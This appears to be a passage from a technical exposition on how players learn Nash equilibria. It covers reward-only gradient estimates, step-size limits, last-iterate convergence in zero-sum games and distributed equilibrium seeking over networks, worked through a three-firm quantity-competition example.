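(uᵢ(xᵢ + δ) − uᵢ(xᵢ − δ)) / 2δ,

which is the usual approximation to a slope. The others are flipping coins too, but their flips are independent of this player's, so their effects cancel on average. A player who chooses d numbers draws a random direction of length 1 instead of flipping a coin, and multiplies the estimate by d. Near the edge of its range, a player first shifts its pivot slightly inward so that both trial choices are allowed.

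Suppose the three firms have pivots (20, 20, 20) and δ is 2. If its rivals produce exactly 20, firm 1 earns 616 by producing 22 and 576 by producing 18, so its estimate of the slope is either +308 or −288. The average of the two is 10, the true slope, but a single estimate is typically off by about 300. The firm would have to average about 90,000 rounds at the same pivots to reduce the typical error to 1.

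Choosing δ involves a trade-off between bias and noise. Bravo and colleagues show that the bias, which is the gap between the average estimate and the true slope, shrinks at least in proportion to δ, while the typical size of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/δ. In the three-firm game the bias is zero because the profits are quadratic. With the curved price formula (200 − s)²/400 from the previous section, it is 0.0075δ², or 0.03 when δ is 2. δ still has to shrink, because a firm that keeps trying outputs two units from its pivot never settles.

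Most of the noise comes from the size of the reward, since firm 1 divides its whole profit of about 600 by δ. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, point out that a player can subtract the previous round's reward from the current one. In the example, this cuts the typical error from about 300 to about 40, as long as the pivots have barely moved between the two rounds.

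Bravo and colleagues prove that play converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that meets Rosen's uniqueness condition, provided γ and δ shrink at suitable rates. The step sizes γ must add up to infinity, so that play can travel any distance. Over all rounds, the sum of γδ must be finite to limit the total bias, and the sum of γ²/δ² must be finite to limit the total noise. For example, γ could shrink like 1/t and δ like t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds. These conditions contain no constant that depends on the payoffs, so players can meet them without knowing anything about one another. The result assumes that all players update at the same time, and Bravo and colleagues leave open whether it holds without that assumption.

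### Why the coin flips must be private

The estimate works only if the flips are independent. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies a deceiver who obtains a signal about a victim's flip before choosing its own action, and adds that signal to its own experiment. The victim's estimate then includes the effect of the deceiver's choice on the victim's reward, and this error does not vanish as δ shrinks.

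Suppose firm 2 learns firm 1's flip in the three-firm game and adds it to its own. At (20, 20, 20), each unit that firm 2 adds lowers firm 1's profit by 20. Firm 1's average slope estimate therefore falls from +10 to −10, and firm 1 cuts its output when it should raise it. Play settles near (17.1, 24.3, 14.3), where firm 2 earns about 590 instead of 400 and firm 1 earns about 588 instead of 900. If firm 2 learns the flip only half the time, firm 1's slope estimate is still biased, but by half as much.

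Shared random numbers, which also spoil the single-bit rule, could cause this without anyone intending it. All three firms would experiment in the same direction in every round, so each would measure how its profit changes when all three expand together and conclude that it should produce less. Their outputs would settle near (16.7, 13.3, 10), at a price of 60 instead of the equilibrium price of 40. Total profit would rise from 1,400 to about 1,667, at the customers' expense.

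### How fast reward-only players converge

For strongly monotone games, Bravo and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) after T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) improves the rate to T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so the same cut takes about 100 times as many rounds. No reward-only rule can do better in general, because the same limit applies to a single player with no rivals. Under the 2021 rule, a player experiments widely where it has room and narrowly near the edge of its range, and narrows its experiments over time.

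The simpler rule with coin flips is almost as good. *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (2021) treats the rule's average estimate as the exact gradient of a slightly different game, which is also strongly monotone. The bias then shifts the equilibrium slightly instead of adding a new error every round. The number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared distance to the original equilibrium below ε falls from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε². Tang and colleagues prove the same rate while requiring less smoothness of the payoffs.

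### When the game is only monotone

If a game is monotone but not strongly monotone, m can be zero, and the factor in the convergence proof becomes 1 + γ²L². The distance to equilibrium can then grow. For example, if player 1 earns (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) and player 2 earns the negative of that, the equilibrium is (1, 1). Simultaneous gradient steps multiply the distance from it by √(1 + γ²) every round, however small γ is.

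The standard remedy, Tikhonov regularisation, subtracts (ε/2)xᵢ² from each player's payoff, the same change that can make a game monotone. With small steps, play then converges, but to a shifted equilibrium. In the example, an ε of 0.1 moves it to about (0.89, 1.09). The players must therefore reduce ε as they learn, slowly enough for play to keep up with the moving equilibrium. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour earlier used this idea to prove that players who see only their rewards reach an equilibrium in merely monotone games.

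The convergence rate depends on the type of game. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves a rate of about T^(−1/4), with high probability, for two opposed players whose payoffs are linear in each player's own choice.

### A shared limit needs a shared price

So far, each player's allowed range has not depended on what the others do. Suppose now that the three firms ship their goods through a port that handles at most 48 units in total, fewer than the 60 they produce at the old equilibrium. At (16, 16, 16), every firm would like to produce more, but the port is full, and none would gain by producing less, so no firm can improve alone. The same is true of many other ways to divide the 48 units, so the equilibrium is no longer unique even though the game is strongly monotone.

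Charging every firm the same price per unit shipped selects one of these divisions. When total output is 48, the good sells for 52, so at a port price of λ the firms want to produce 42 − λ, 32 − λ and 22 − λ. These add up to 48 when λ is 16, which gives outputs of (26, 16, 6). Rosen's paper already covered shared limits. In it, the weights on the players determine which equilibrium is selected, and equal weights give a common price.

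Tatarenko and Kamgarpour show how players can learn this outcome when each sees only its own reward and how far the total exceeds the limit. Each firm keeps its own copy of the price, raising it when the port is over capacity and lowering it when the port is under capacity. It subtracts the price times the excess from its profit and uses the result to estimate its slope. All the firms see the same excess, so their copies agree if they start from the same value. Otherwise a coordinator has to broadcast the price.

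The proof treats the price as an extra player whose reward is the price times the excess. Because that reward is linear in the price, the enlarged game is monotone but not strongly monotone, so the method regularises the price to compensate. The expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate close to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. If each player can also observe its reward at the pivots, the rate improves to about t^(−1/2). The conditions concern how fast the step size and the other settings shrink, so no player has to know m.

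The common price gives firms an opportunity to cheat. If firm 3 always acts on a price that is 6 lower than the one its rivals use, the outputs become (24, 14, 10), and firm 3's profit rises from 132 to 220. The limit also binds only in the long run, and the firms' total output can exceed 48 while they are learning, so the method does not suit a limit that must never be broken.

### What a step size assumes about rivals

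In the three-firm game, we can calculate the effect of a step size exactly. Let eᵢ be firm i's error, meaning its output minus its equilibrium output, and let S be the sum of the three errors. Firm i's slope is −(S + eᵢ), so a step of γ multiplies S by 1 − 4γ and the difference between any two firms' errors by 1 − γ.

| Step size | Total error is multiplied by | Differences are multiplied by | Result |
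|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Converges |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Converges as fast as possible |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | The total can swing for ever |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.4 | The total error grows by 40% a round |

A step of 0.5 moves each player to their best reply to the last round, which is why simultaneous best replies alternated between (31, 21, 11) and (29, 19, 9) in the previous section.

With n firms, the total error is multiplied by 1 − (n + 1)γ each round, so it shrinks only if γ is below 2/(n + 1). The limit is 0.5 for three firms, 0.4 for four and about 0.095 for twenty. If three firms have settled on the ideal step of 0.4 and a fourth, similar firm enters and uses it too, any error in the total swings back and forth forever. A fifth firm makes the error grow. The original firms have changed nothing, and a firm that sees only its rivals' total output cannot tell whether that output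 comes from two rivals or six.

The general proof covers only step sizes below 2m/L², which is 0.125 for three firms and about 0.0045 for twenty. This limit is lower than necessary here because the proof does not use the game's potential. In the two-player game with g₁₂ = 3 and g₂₁ = −3, which has no potential, the proof's limit of 4/13 is exact.

Firms can also use different steps. Play in a market of this kind converges if and only if every γᵢ is below 2 and

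γ₁/(2 − γ₁) + … + γₙ/(2 − γₙ) < 1.

If firm 1 uses a step size of 0.9 and the other two use 0.1, the sum is 0.92 and play converges. If the other two use 0.2 instead, the sum is 1.04 and play does not converge, even though 0.2 would be safe if all three firms used it.

### Shrinking steps

A step size that shrinks like c/t eventually falls below any safe limit, so nobody has to know the limit. For this reason, *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2020) offers shrinking steps for players who learn about one another through neighbours. A safe fixed step exists in that setting, but the players would find it hard to calculate without a coordinator.

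Shrinking steps slow learning, and how much depends on c. With exact slopes and steps of 0.1/t, the differences between the three firms' errors take about five billion rounds to fall to a tenth of their starting size, compared with 22 rounds for a fixed step of 0.1. A larger c is eventually faster, but it can make errors grow sharply at first. If twenty firms use steps of 1/t, the error in total output grows about 185,000-fold over the first ten rounds before it shrinks. Real firms would hit zero output or full capacity long before the error grew that large, and might swing between the two.

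Noise is a better reason to shrink the steps. With a fixed step, play keeps reacting to the latest noisy slope and hovers around the equilibrium, while shrinking steps average the noise out. If the step in round t is c/t, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T, which is the best possible rate. This requires c to be large enough compared with 1/m, and m depends on every player's payoffs.

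### Adaptive steps

*Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (Jordan, Lin and Zhou, 2023) removes the need to know m. Earlier adaptive rules set the step from all players' gradients, but players who could share those would have little need to learn. Under the paper's rule, AdaOGD, each player draws a random whole number in every round from a geometric distribution with mean log(T + 10), where T is the planned number of rounds. The player keeps the largest number it has drawn so far, M, and takes a step of √(1 + M)/(t + 1) times its slope. The multiplier √(1 + M) serves as c. It rises slowly and eventually exceeds 1/m, whatever m is. If T is 10,000, the multiplier is typically around 3 at the start and nearly 10 by the end.

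If every player uses the rule in a strongly monotone game, the expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (log T)³/T, only slightly slower than 1/T. But the guarantee can be weak when m is small. Jordan and colleagues' bound on a single player's regret contains the factor e^(1/(m² log(T + 10))). With a million rounds, this factor is about 1,400 if m is 0.1 and nearly four trillion if m is 0.05, which makes the bound too large to be useful in the second case.

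AdaOGD also needs slopes, though they can be noisy. In some markets, a firm can learn its slope without knowing what other choices would have earned. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 2 dollars, sells them for 5, and throws away any left over each evening. When it sells out, it doesn't know how many customers it turned away, so it can't calculate the profit from a much larger order. But it knows that one more paper would have earned 3 dollars. On any other day, one more would have lost 2. The shop therefore gets a slope of +3 or −2 every day by noticing whether it sold out.

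### Which constants remain, and who could estimate them

| Rule | Each player sees | Expected squared distance after T rounds | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play, fixed step | Its exact slope | Shrinks by a fixed factor each round | m and L |
| Gradient play, step c/t | A noisy slope | 1/T | m, to choose c |
| AdaOGD, by Jordan and colleagues | A noisy slope | (log T)³/T | The number of rounds |
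| Coin flips, by Bravo and colleagues | Its reward | T^(−1/3) | A lower bound on m |
| Shaped experiments, by Lin and colleagues | Its reward | T^(−1/2), up to logarithms | m and the largest possible reward |

The rule of Lin and colleagues takes the constant m as an input. In their example of quantity competition, m is the rate at which the price falls as total output rises, which they assume the firms do not know. For sellers who learn from their own revenue, Chen and colleagues cite the results of Lin and colleagues, which need m, and of Jordan and colleagues, which need slopes. Sellers with neither can use the shrinking schedule of Bravo and colleagues, which still converges but without a guaranteed speed.

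A player can sometimes estimate m. In the three-firm game, firm 1's coin flips are independent of its rivals' flips, so it can estimate the slope of the price by comparing the average price after heads with the average after tails. With δ = 2, the difference should be 4 times the slope. After 100 rounds at the same pivots, the estimate is typically off by about 14%. In the price-setting game that Chen and colleagues study, m is at least (2 − μ) times the smallest effect that any seller's price has on its own sales. A seller can measure its own effect but not the smallest one, so the sellers need one public lower bound on the smallest effect.

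Choosing a fixed step also requires L, which in the quantity game depends on the number of firms. Players don't need L if they all pass the one-bit check from the previous section. Each player can then safely use any step up to 1 divided by the effect of its own choice on its slope, and steps may differ between players. For the three sellers in the previous section, the own effect is 4 and the rivals' effects add up to 1, so each seller can use a step of 0.25, and the largest error falls by at least three quarters every round. Adding a fourth seller of the same kind would not change the safe step, because the own effect would still be 4 and the rivals' effects would add up to only 1.5.

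## Two-player zero-sum games: knowing the other side's objective by assumption

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoff function also knows the opponent's, which is the negative of its own. Each player can therefore compute an equilibrium alone with a linear program before the first round. If there are several equilibria, the players do not need to agree on one, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

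Assuming the game is zero-sum is also fairly safe. In matching pennies, Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, so if she shows heads at random half the time, she averages 0 whatever Bob does. If Bob also wants a match, she misses the chance to earn 1 every round, but she still averages 0.

A game can have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game even if its payoffs do not add up to zero. Suppose showing heads lowers Bob's payoff by 0.2 and Alice does not know this. Adding 0.2 to Alice's payoff whenever Bob shows heads would make the game zero-sum without changing any of her decisions, so the equilibria are the same, although Alice can no longer work out Bob's payoffs. Two players can check whether their game has this structure with the tables of double differences from the potential test. Each table must be the negative of the other, so with whole-number payoffs the tables'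 fingerprints must add up to a multiple of p.

### Averages settle while play circles

Zero-sum players who do not know the payoffs can still find an equilibrium by keeping their regret low. Define the gap of a profile as the most Alice could gain by switching alone plus the most Bob could gain by switching alone. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If u is Alice's payoff and xₜ and yₜ are the two strategies in round t, the regrets after T rounds are

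Alice: maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Bob: Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y).

When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs they actually received cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The sum is therefore T times the gap of the two average strategies, so the gap equals the total regret divided by T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for zero-sum games on networks too.

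The strategies the players use can behave quite differently. Suppose Alice starts by showing heads 70% of the time and Bob 50%, and both use gradient play with a step size of 0.025.

| Round | Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 49.5% | 28.3% | 0.44 |
| 32 | 26.6% | 51.1% | 0.49 |
| 47 | 49.3% | 75.3% | 0.52 |
| 63 | 77.4% | 50.1% | 0.55 |
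| Average of rounds 0 to 62 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 0.02 |

Bob moves towards tails because Alice favours heads, Alice follows him, and Bob moves away again. Over one circle, Alice's regret is about 1.1 and Bob's about 0.4, and their sum divided by 63 is the gap of the averages. But each circle is wider than the last, as expected in a game with a potentialness score of 0. Smaller steps slow the widening but do not reverse it. Standard rules for players who see only their rewards have the same trouble. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists two players who both use EXP3, the best known of these rules, as failing to converge.

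The circling matters when players learn and act at the same time. Suppose the two sides of the coin are two gates. Alice guards one each night, and Bob tries to enter by the other. If Bob learns the schedule she is using in round 63, he can pick the gate she guards less often and win about 0.55 a night. Her average schedule would have given him almost nothing, and she could switch to it because it is only one number. But if a neural network chooses her moves, it is not clear how to average the networks from different rounds.

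The guarantee also has to hold in every round. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that players who know when the game ends could run any low-regret rule and play their average strategies in the final round. That would meet a target for the final round but leave the earlier rounds without a guarantee.

### Turning averages into current play

Now suppose that Alice does not know the payoffs, and after each round she sees only whether she won. She still knows that Bob's payoff table is the negative of hers, but she can't fill in her own because she does not see Bob's choices.

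Cai, Wei and colleagues gave the first rule with a proven convergence rate for current play in this setting. Each player estimates the loss of each choice from its own results and shifts probability away from choices with high estimated losses. The rule also pulls each player towards an even mix, less strongly over time. After T rounds the gap is at most proportional to T^(−1/8) with high probability, or T^(−1/6) in expectation with other settings, up to logarithmic factors. At the T^(−1/8) rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

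The 2025 paper by Cai, Luo and colleagues improved the rate to T^(−1/5) by making players use their averages as they go. It is easiest to follow when each player sees what every choice would have earned:

1. Each player privately runs a low-regret rule, which produces a hidden strategy in each round.
2. The player uses the average of its hidden strategies so far.
3. It sees what each of its choices would earn against the opponent's average.
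4. It multiplies these payoffs by the number of rounds and subtracts the payoffs it worked out for earlier rounds. This gives the payoffs against the opponent's newest hidden strategy.
5. It feeds them to the hidden rule, which produces the next strategy.

For example, suppose Bob's hidden strategy shows heads 50% of the time in round 1 and 30% in round 2. In round 2 he plays the average, 40%, so heads would earn Alice −0.2. She calculates 2 × (−0.2) − 0 = −0.4, which is what heads would earn against his hidden 30%. The two hidden rules therefore run as if they were playing each other directly. The hidden strategies may cycle, but the players play only the averages. The fourth step requires payoffs that are linear in the opponent's strategy.

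When players see only their rewards, they must estimate the payoffs in the third step by keeping their strategies fixed for a block of rounds and mixing in a little random experimentation. The blocks must be long because the fourth step multiplies any error in block t by about t. In the proof, block t lasts about t⁴ rounds, so k blocks take about k⁵/5 rounds. The gap after k blocks is proportional to 1/k, up to logarithms, which gives the rate of T^(−1/5) over T rounds. Ten blocks take about 25,000 rounds and twenty take about 720,000, before counting a factor for the number of choices. The players must also start each block at the same time.

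### A 2026 rule without blocks

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reach T^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in every round with high probability. Their players update after each round and share nothing. Each player does the following:

1. It draws a choice from its current strategy and sees its loss, a number between 0 and 1.
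2. It estimates the loss of the choice it made as loss/probability and the loss of every other choice as 0. The estimates are right on average.
3. From each choice's estimate it subtracts τ/probability. This favours rare choices and keeps the strategy away from the edges.
4. For each choice, it adds η times the adjusted estimate to 1/probability. It then adds the same constant to all these numbers, chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

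Suppose Alice shows tails 20% of the time, and this round she shows tails and loses 1. If τ and η are both 0.1, the estimate for tails is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the estimate for heads is −0.125. The inverse of her probability of showing tails rises from 5 to about 5.44, so she now shows tails 18.4% of the time.

The fourth step keeps large loss estimates from drastically changing the probabilities of rare choices. A loss of 1 on a choice with probability 1% gives an estimate of 100. Without the third step, this rule lowers the probability to about 0.91%. A rule that multiplies probabilities by e^(−η·estimate), as EXP3 does, would divide the 1% by about 22,000.

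The pull in the third step shifts the point where play settles by an amount proportional to τ, and random noise adds an error of about √(η/τ). In the paper, τ shrinks over time like T^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and η shrinks like T^(−3/4), so both errors are about T^(−1/4).

| Rule, for players who see only rewards | Gap after T rounds | Rounds to cut the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cai, Wei and colleagues, with high probability | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |
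| Cai, Wei and colleagues, in expectation | T^(−1/6) | 1 million times as many |
| Cai, Luo and colleagues | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Any low-regret rule, averages only | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

The faster rate does not yet give a designer a better guarantee. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) works out that the bound in the 2026 proof also grows with the square of the number of choices, d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees a gap of ε after d⁸/ε⁴ rounds, compared with d/ε⁵ for the rule with blocks. With ten choices and a gap of 0.1, that is a trillion rounds against a million. Fiegel and colleagues expect their rule to do much better in practice than the constants in their proof suggest.

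### Why playing well hides the game

The rate of T^(−1/4) is close to the best possible. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Harder Path* with a small matrix game whose entries are the probabilities that Alice loses the round.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Alice plays bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Alice does not know whether ε is, say, 0.05 or −0.05. She should play top about 59% of the time if ε is 0.05 and about 43% if it is −0.05. Bob should play left half the time in both cases. But when he does, Alice loses exactly half her rounds whatever she plays and whatever ε is, so she learns nothing about ε.

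Alice can learn only while Bob plays badly. If he plays left 60% of the time, top loses 52.3% of rounds when ε is 0.05 and 54.3% when it is −0.05, and she needs roughly 2,500 plays of top to tell the two cases apart. If he plays left 51% of the time, the difference is a tenth as large and she needs about 250,000.

If Bob is off by δ, Alice needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/(δε)² to detect ε. Suppose a rule guarantees a gap that shrinks like T^(−a). Bob's error δ must then shrink at least that fast, so after T rounds Alice can detect only values of ε larger than about T^(−(1/2 − a)). For smaller values she has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves a gap of at least ε/2. The guarantee can therefore hold only if a ≤ 1/2 − a, or a ≤ 1/4.

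Later papers cite this bound in two forms. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives T^(−1/3), while the abstract of *The Harder Path* gives T^(−1/4). Both are correct, because T^(−1/3) applies to the expected gap and T^(−1/4) to the root-mean-square gap and to high-probability guarantees. When only the expected gap is bounded, Bob can play left every time in a small random share of rounds. A share of T^(−1/3) adds only about T^(−1/3) to the expected gap and gives Alice about T^(2/3) informative rounds, enough to detect an ε of about T^(−1/3). A guarantee that covers every round at once with high probability rules out such rounds. Fiegel and colleagues matched the high-probability limit in 2026, up to logarithms.

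The limit does not apply to averages because Bob can keep playing far from equilibrium as long as his errors to the left and right cancel.

### What a little coordination buys

Players who share one random number before the game can reach T^(−1/3) in expectation. In the 2025 paper, Fiegel and colleagues use the number to schedule exploring rounds for both players, which become rarer over time. Both players follow a low-regret rule in these rounds and play the averages from the exploring rounds so far in all others. After a million rounds, they have explored about 15,000 times and are exploring in about 1% of rounds. They have to explore together because the proof for averages cancels their payoffs round by round. The shared number cannot help them beat the limits above, since the proof of those limits already allows for it.

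Seeing each other's choices helps far more. In the small game, Alice can look only at the rounds where she played top and Bob played left. She loses 61.7% of these if ε is 0.05 and 71.7% if it is −0.05, so about a hundred of them are enough to tell which value is right, even if Bob is playing perfectly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* proves that current play can then converge at T^(−1/2), as fast as averages. The players still have to explore carefully. Mixing the best strategy found so far with uniformly random choices gives only T^(−1/4) in that paper's analysis, because learning how good a strategy is requires trying bad ones against it.

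Zhang improves the bound to √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. If each player has ten choices, this reduces the number of rounds in the guarantee by a factor of about 1,000. The players reveal only their actions, which rivals often see anyway, as when sellers post their prices.

Zero-sum payoffs can also help players coordinate. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies games whose state changes from round to round. Each player sees the state and its own reward, from which it can infer the opponent's. Two players who start from the same initial values can therefore keep identical estimates of each state's value without exchanging messages. They converge at a rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability, up to logarithms, whereas Cai, Wei and colleagues had proved a rate slightly worse than T^(−1/9). The result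 requires that, whatever the players do, they can expect to visit every state within some fixed number of rounds, although they do not need to know that number. The bound also grows quickly as the players put more weight on the distant future, because it contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−9/4), where γ is the weight on a reward one round later. This factor is about 180 when γ is 0.9 and about 32,000 when γ is 0.99.

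## Sharing actions through a network when players see only their neighbours

So far, each player has seen either everyone's choices or at least its own slope or reward. In a large network, a player may hear from only a few others although its payoff depends on everyone. A drone, for example, may have to hold a formation with drones beyond its radio range. Players can learn about the others' choices by passing estimates of them from neighbour to neighbour. Engineers design these methods mainly for radios, vehicles and robots that follow a common protocol, but the three-firm game also illustrates how they work.

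A communication graph has one point for each player and a link between any two players who exchange messages. Suppose the three firms form a line, so that firm 2 talks to both of the others but firms 1 and 3 don't talk to each other, and that all three must choose their outputs before the market opens, so they cannot work out total output from the price.

### Averaging estimates before each step

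The standard algorithm combines gradient play with averaging. Ye and Hu (2016), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach*, gave an early version. In the form that Bianchi and Grammatico use, each player does the following in every round:

1. It keeps a list with one entry for each player. Its own entry is its actual choice, and the others are estimates.
2. It sends the list to its neighbours and receives theirs.
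3. It replaces its list with a weighted average of its own list and the lists it received. The weights add up to 1.
4. It calculates the slope of its own payoff as if the averaged list were correct, and moves its own entry by the step size times that slope.

Firms 1 and 3 each put a weight of 3/4 on their own list and 1/4 on firm 2's. Firm 2 puts 1/2 on its own list and 1/4 on each of the others. The step size is 0.1. All three firms start at 20 units, and all know this.

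| | Firm 1's list | Firm 2's list | Firm 3's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Slopes in round 1 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| After round 1 | 21, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 19 |
| Averages in round 2 | 20.75, 20, 20 | 20.25, 20, 19.75 | 20, 20, 19.25 |
| Slopes in round 2 | +8.5 | 0 | −8.5 |
| After round 2 | 21.6, 20, 20 | 20.25, 20, 19.75 | 20, 20, 18.4 |

After two rounds, firm 1 still believes that firm 3 produces 20 units. Firm 2 has heard of the cut, and in round 3 firm 1 uses firm 2's list to lower its estimate to about 19.94.

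Play converges to (30, 20, 10), but slowly. Firm 1 needs about 93 rounds to come within one unit of its equilibrium output, compared with 22 if all the firms saw one another's outputs. Part of the delay comes from the third step, which pulls firm 1's own output back towards firm 2's outdated estimate of it. Some versions avoid this by leaving a player's own choice out of the average. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs* (Salehisadaghiani and Pavel, 2016) describes one, a gossip method in which one player contacts a neighbour each round, the two average their estimates, and both take a gradient step.

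The messages contain only estimates of choices. No firm sends its cost or its profit formula, and each calculates its slope privately.

### Sending less

The lists grow with the number of players, so with twenty firms each message contains twenty numbers. In the three-firm game, however, a firm needs to know only the total. A game is called aggregative if each player's payoff depends on their own choice and an aggregate of everyone's choices, such as the sum. For these games, *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag, 2016) develops algorithms in which players pass on estimates of the aggregate instead of full lists. *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence* (2021) points out that this cuts the data sent in each round by a factor of n, the number of players.

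In such a method, each firm keeps an estimate of the average output, which starts at its own output. In each round it takes a weighted average of its estimate and its neighbours' estimates, multiplies by three to estimate the total, and takes a gradient step. It then adds the change in its own output to its estimate. In the example, the estimates after round 1 are 21, 20 and 19. In round 2, firm 1 takes a weighted average of 21 and 20 to get 20.75, estimates the total at 62.25 and raises its output from 21 to about 21.7.

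The three estimates always have the same average as the three true outputs, because the weights that the firms put on any one firm's number add up to 1. Averaging therefore moves the estimates closer together without changing their sum. The method is also faster here, since firm 1 comes within one unit of its equilibrium output after about 45 rounds.

If each payoff depends on only some of the players, a player can keep estimates of just those players' actions. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel use a second graph, the interference graph, to link players who affect each other's payoffs. Two players who communicate then exchange only the estimates that both need. However, players can't relay estimates they don't keep. If firm 3 affected firm 1 but not firm 2, firm 2 would keep no estimate of firm 3's output, so firms 1 and 3 would need a direct link.

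### What the guarantees assume

Convergence proofs for a fixed step size usually assume strong monotonicity, a smooth payoff gradient and a small enough step, as in ordinary gradient play. They also assume that the graph is connected and that the step is small enough for the graph, because players calculate their slopes from estimates that may be wrong. Suppose firm 1 produces 31 units while its rivals produce 30 in total. Its true slope is −2, so it should cut back. If it believes they produce only 20, it calculates a slope of +8 and expands. Estimates therefore have to spread quickly relative to how fast players change their choices.

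Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, turn this into a condition that links the game to the graph. They study a continuous-time version and prove that it converges if

λ₂ > θ²/m + θ.

Here m is the constant from the definition of strong monotonicity, and θ limits how fast the slopes can change as the players' lists change. λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, measures how well connected the graph is. The Laplacian is a matrix with each player's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link.

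For the three firms, m is 1 and θ is √6, so λ₂ has to exceed about 8.4. But λ₂ is 1 for the line and only 3 when every firm is linked to every other, so the guarantee does not cover this game on any graph with ordinary links. The firms could meet the condition on the line by making the averaging nine times as strong. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the eigenvalues of the three-firm system show that it converges on the line without the stronger averaging.

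Step-size conditions are just as conservative. For the three firms in a line, the bound that Bianchi and Grammatico prove allows steps of up to about 0.016, although 0.1 works. They also simulated 20 firms selling in seven markets, where the bound limited the step to about 0.00003. A step 400 times as large still converged, and did so much faster. For players who cannot calculate the bound, they propose shrinking steps, which also converged faster than the small fixed step.

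Someone still has to know that the graph is connected, which no player can tell from its own links. In the version with full lists, every player must also know who the other players are, because the list has an entry for each of them.

### One-way links

Links can run in one direction only, for example when one radio transmits with more power than another. A player can always make the weights it puts on the lists it receives add up to 1, but it cannot easily control how much weight others put on its own list, since it may not know who receives it. Some players then have more influence on the shared estimates than others.

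Suppose firm 1 hears firm 2, firm 2 hears firm 3, and firm 3 hears both of the others. Each firm takes a plain average of its own list and those it receives. If the firms only averaged and never changed their outputs, their lists would converge to a weighted mix of the starting lists, with weights of 2/9 for firm 1, 4/9 for firm 2 and 3/9 for firm 3. These weights are the entries of the Perron–Frobenius eigenvector, which Bianchi and Grammatico call q. Firm 1 cannot work out its 2/9 from its own links because the weights depend on the whole network, including how much influence its listener, firm 3, has.

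A change in firm 1's output enters the shared estimates with a weight of only 2/9. Firm 2's changes count twice as much, so the firms would in effect learn at different speeds. Bianchi and Grammatico correct this by dividing each player's step by its entry in q. The q-weighted average of the lists then moves as in ordinary gradient play with equal steps. The correction also matters for the proof, because averaging brings the lists closer together when distances are weighted by q, whereas strong monotonicity uses ordinary distance. Dividing by q makes both properties hold under the same measure.

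The players can estimate q while they play. Each keeps a second list, which starts with 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and averages it with its neighbours' second lists in every round. Firm 1's second list becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), then (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), then about (0.21, 0.46, 0.33), close to q = (0.22, 0.44, 0.33). This works on any network in which messages can travel from every player to every other, directly or through others. The players still can't get the safe fixed step this way, because it depends on another constant of the network.

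### Machines that do not know how they move

A drone cannot choose its position as directly as a firm can choose to produce 21 units, because it controls only its thrust, and its position also depends on its mass, air resistance and the wind. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies players who do not know these dynamics. Each player uses data in place of a model of its motion, but still knows its own cost function.

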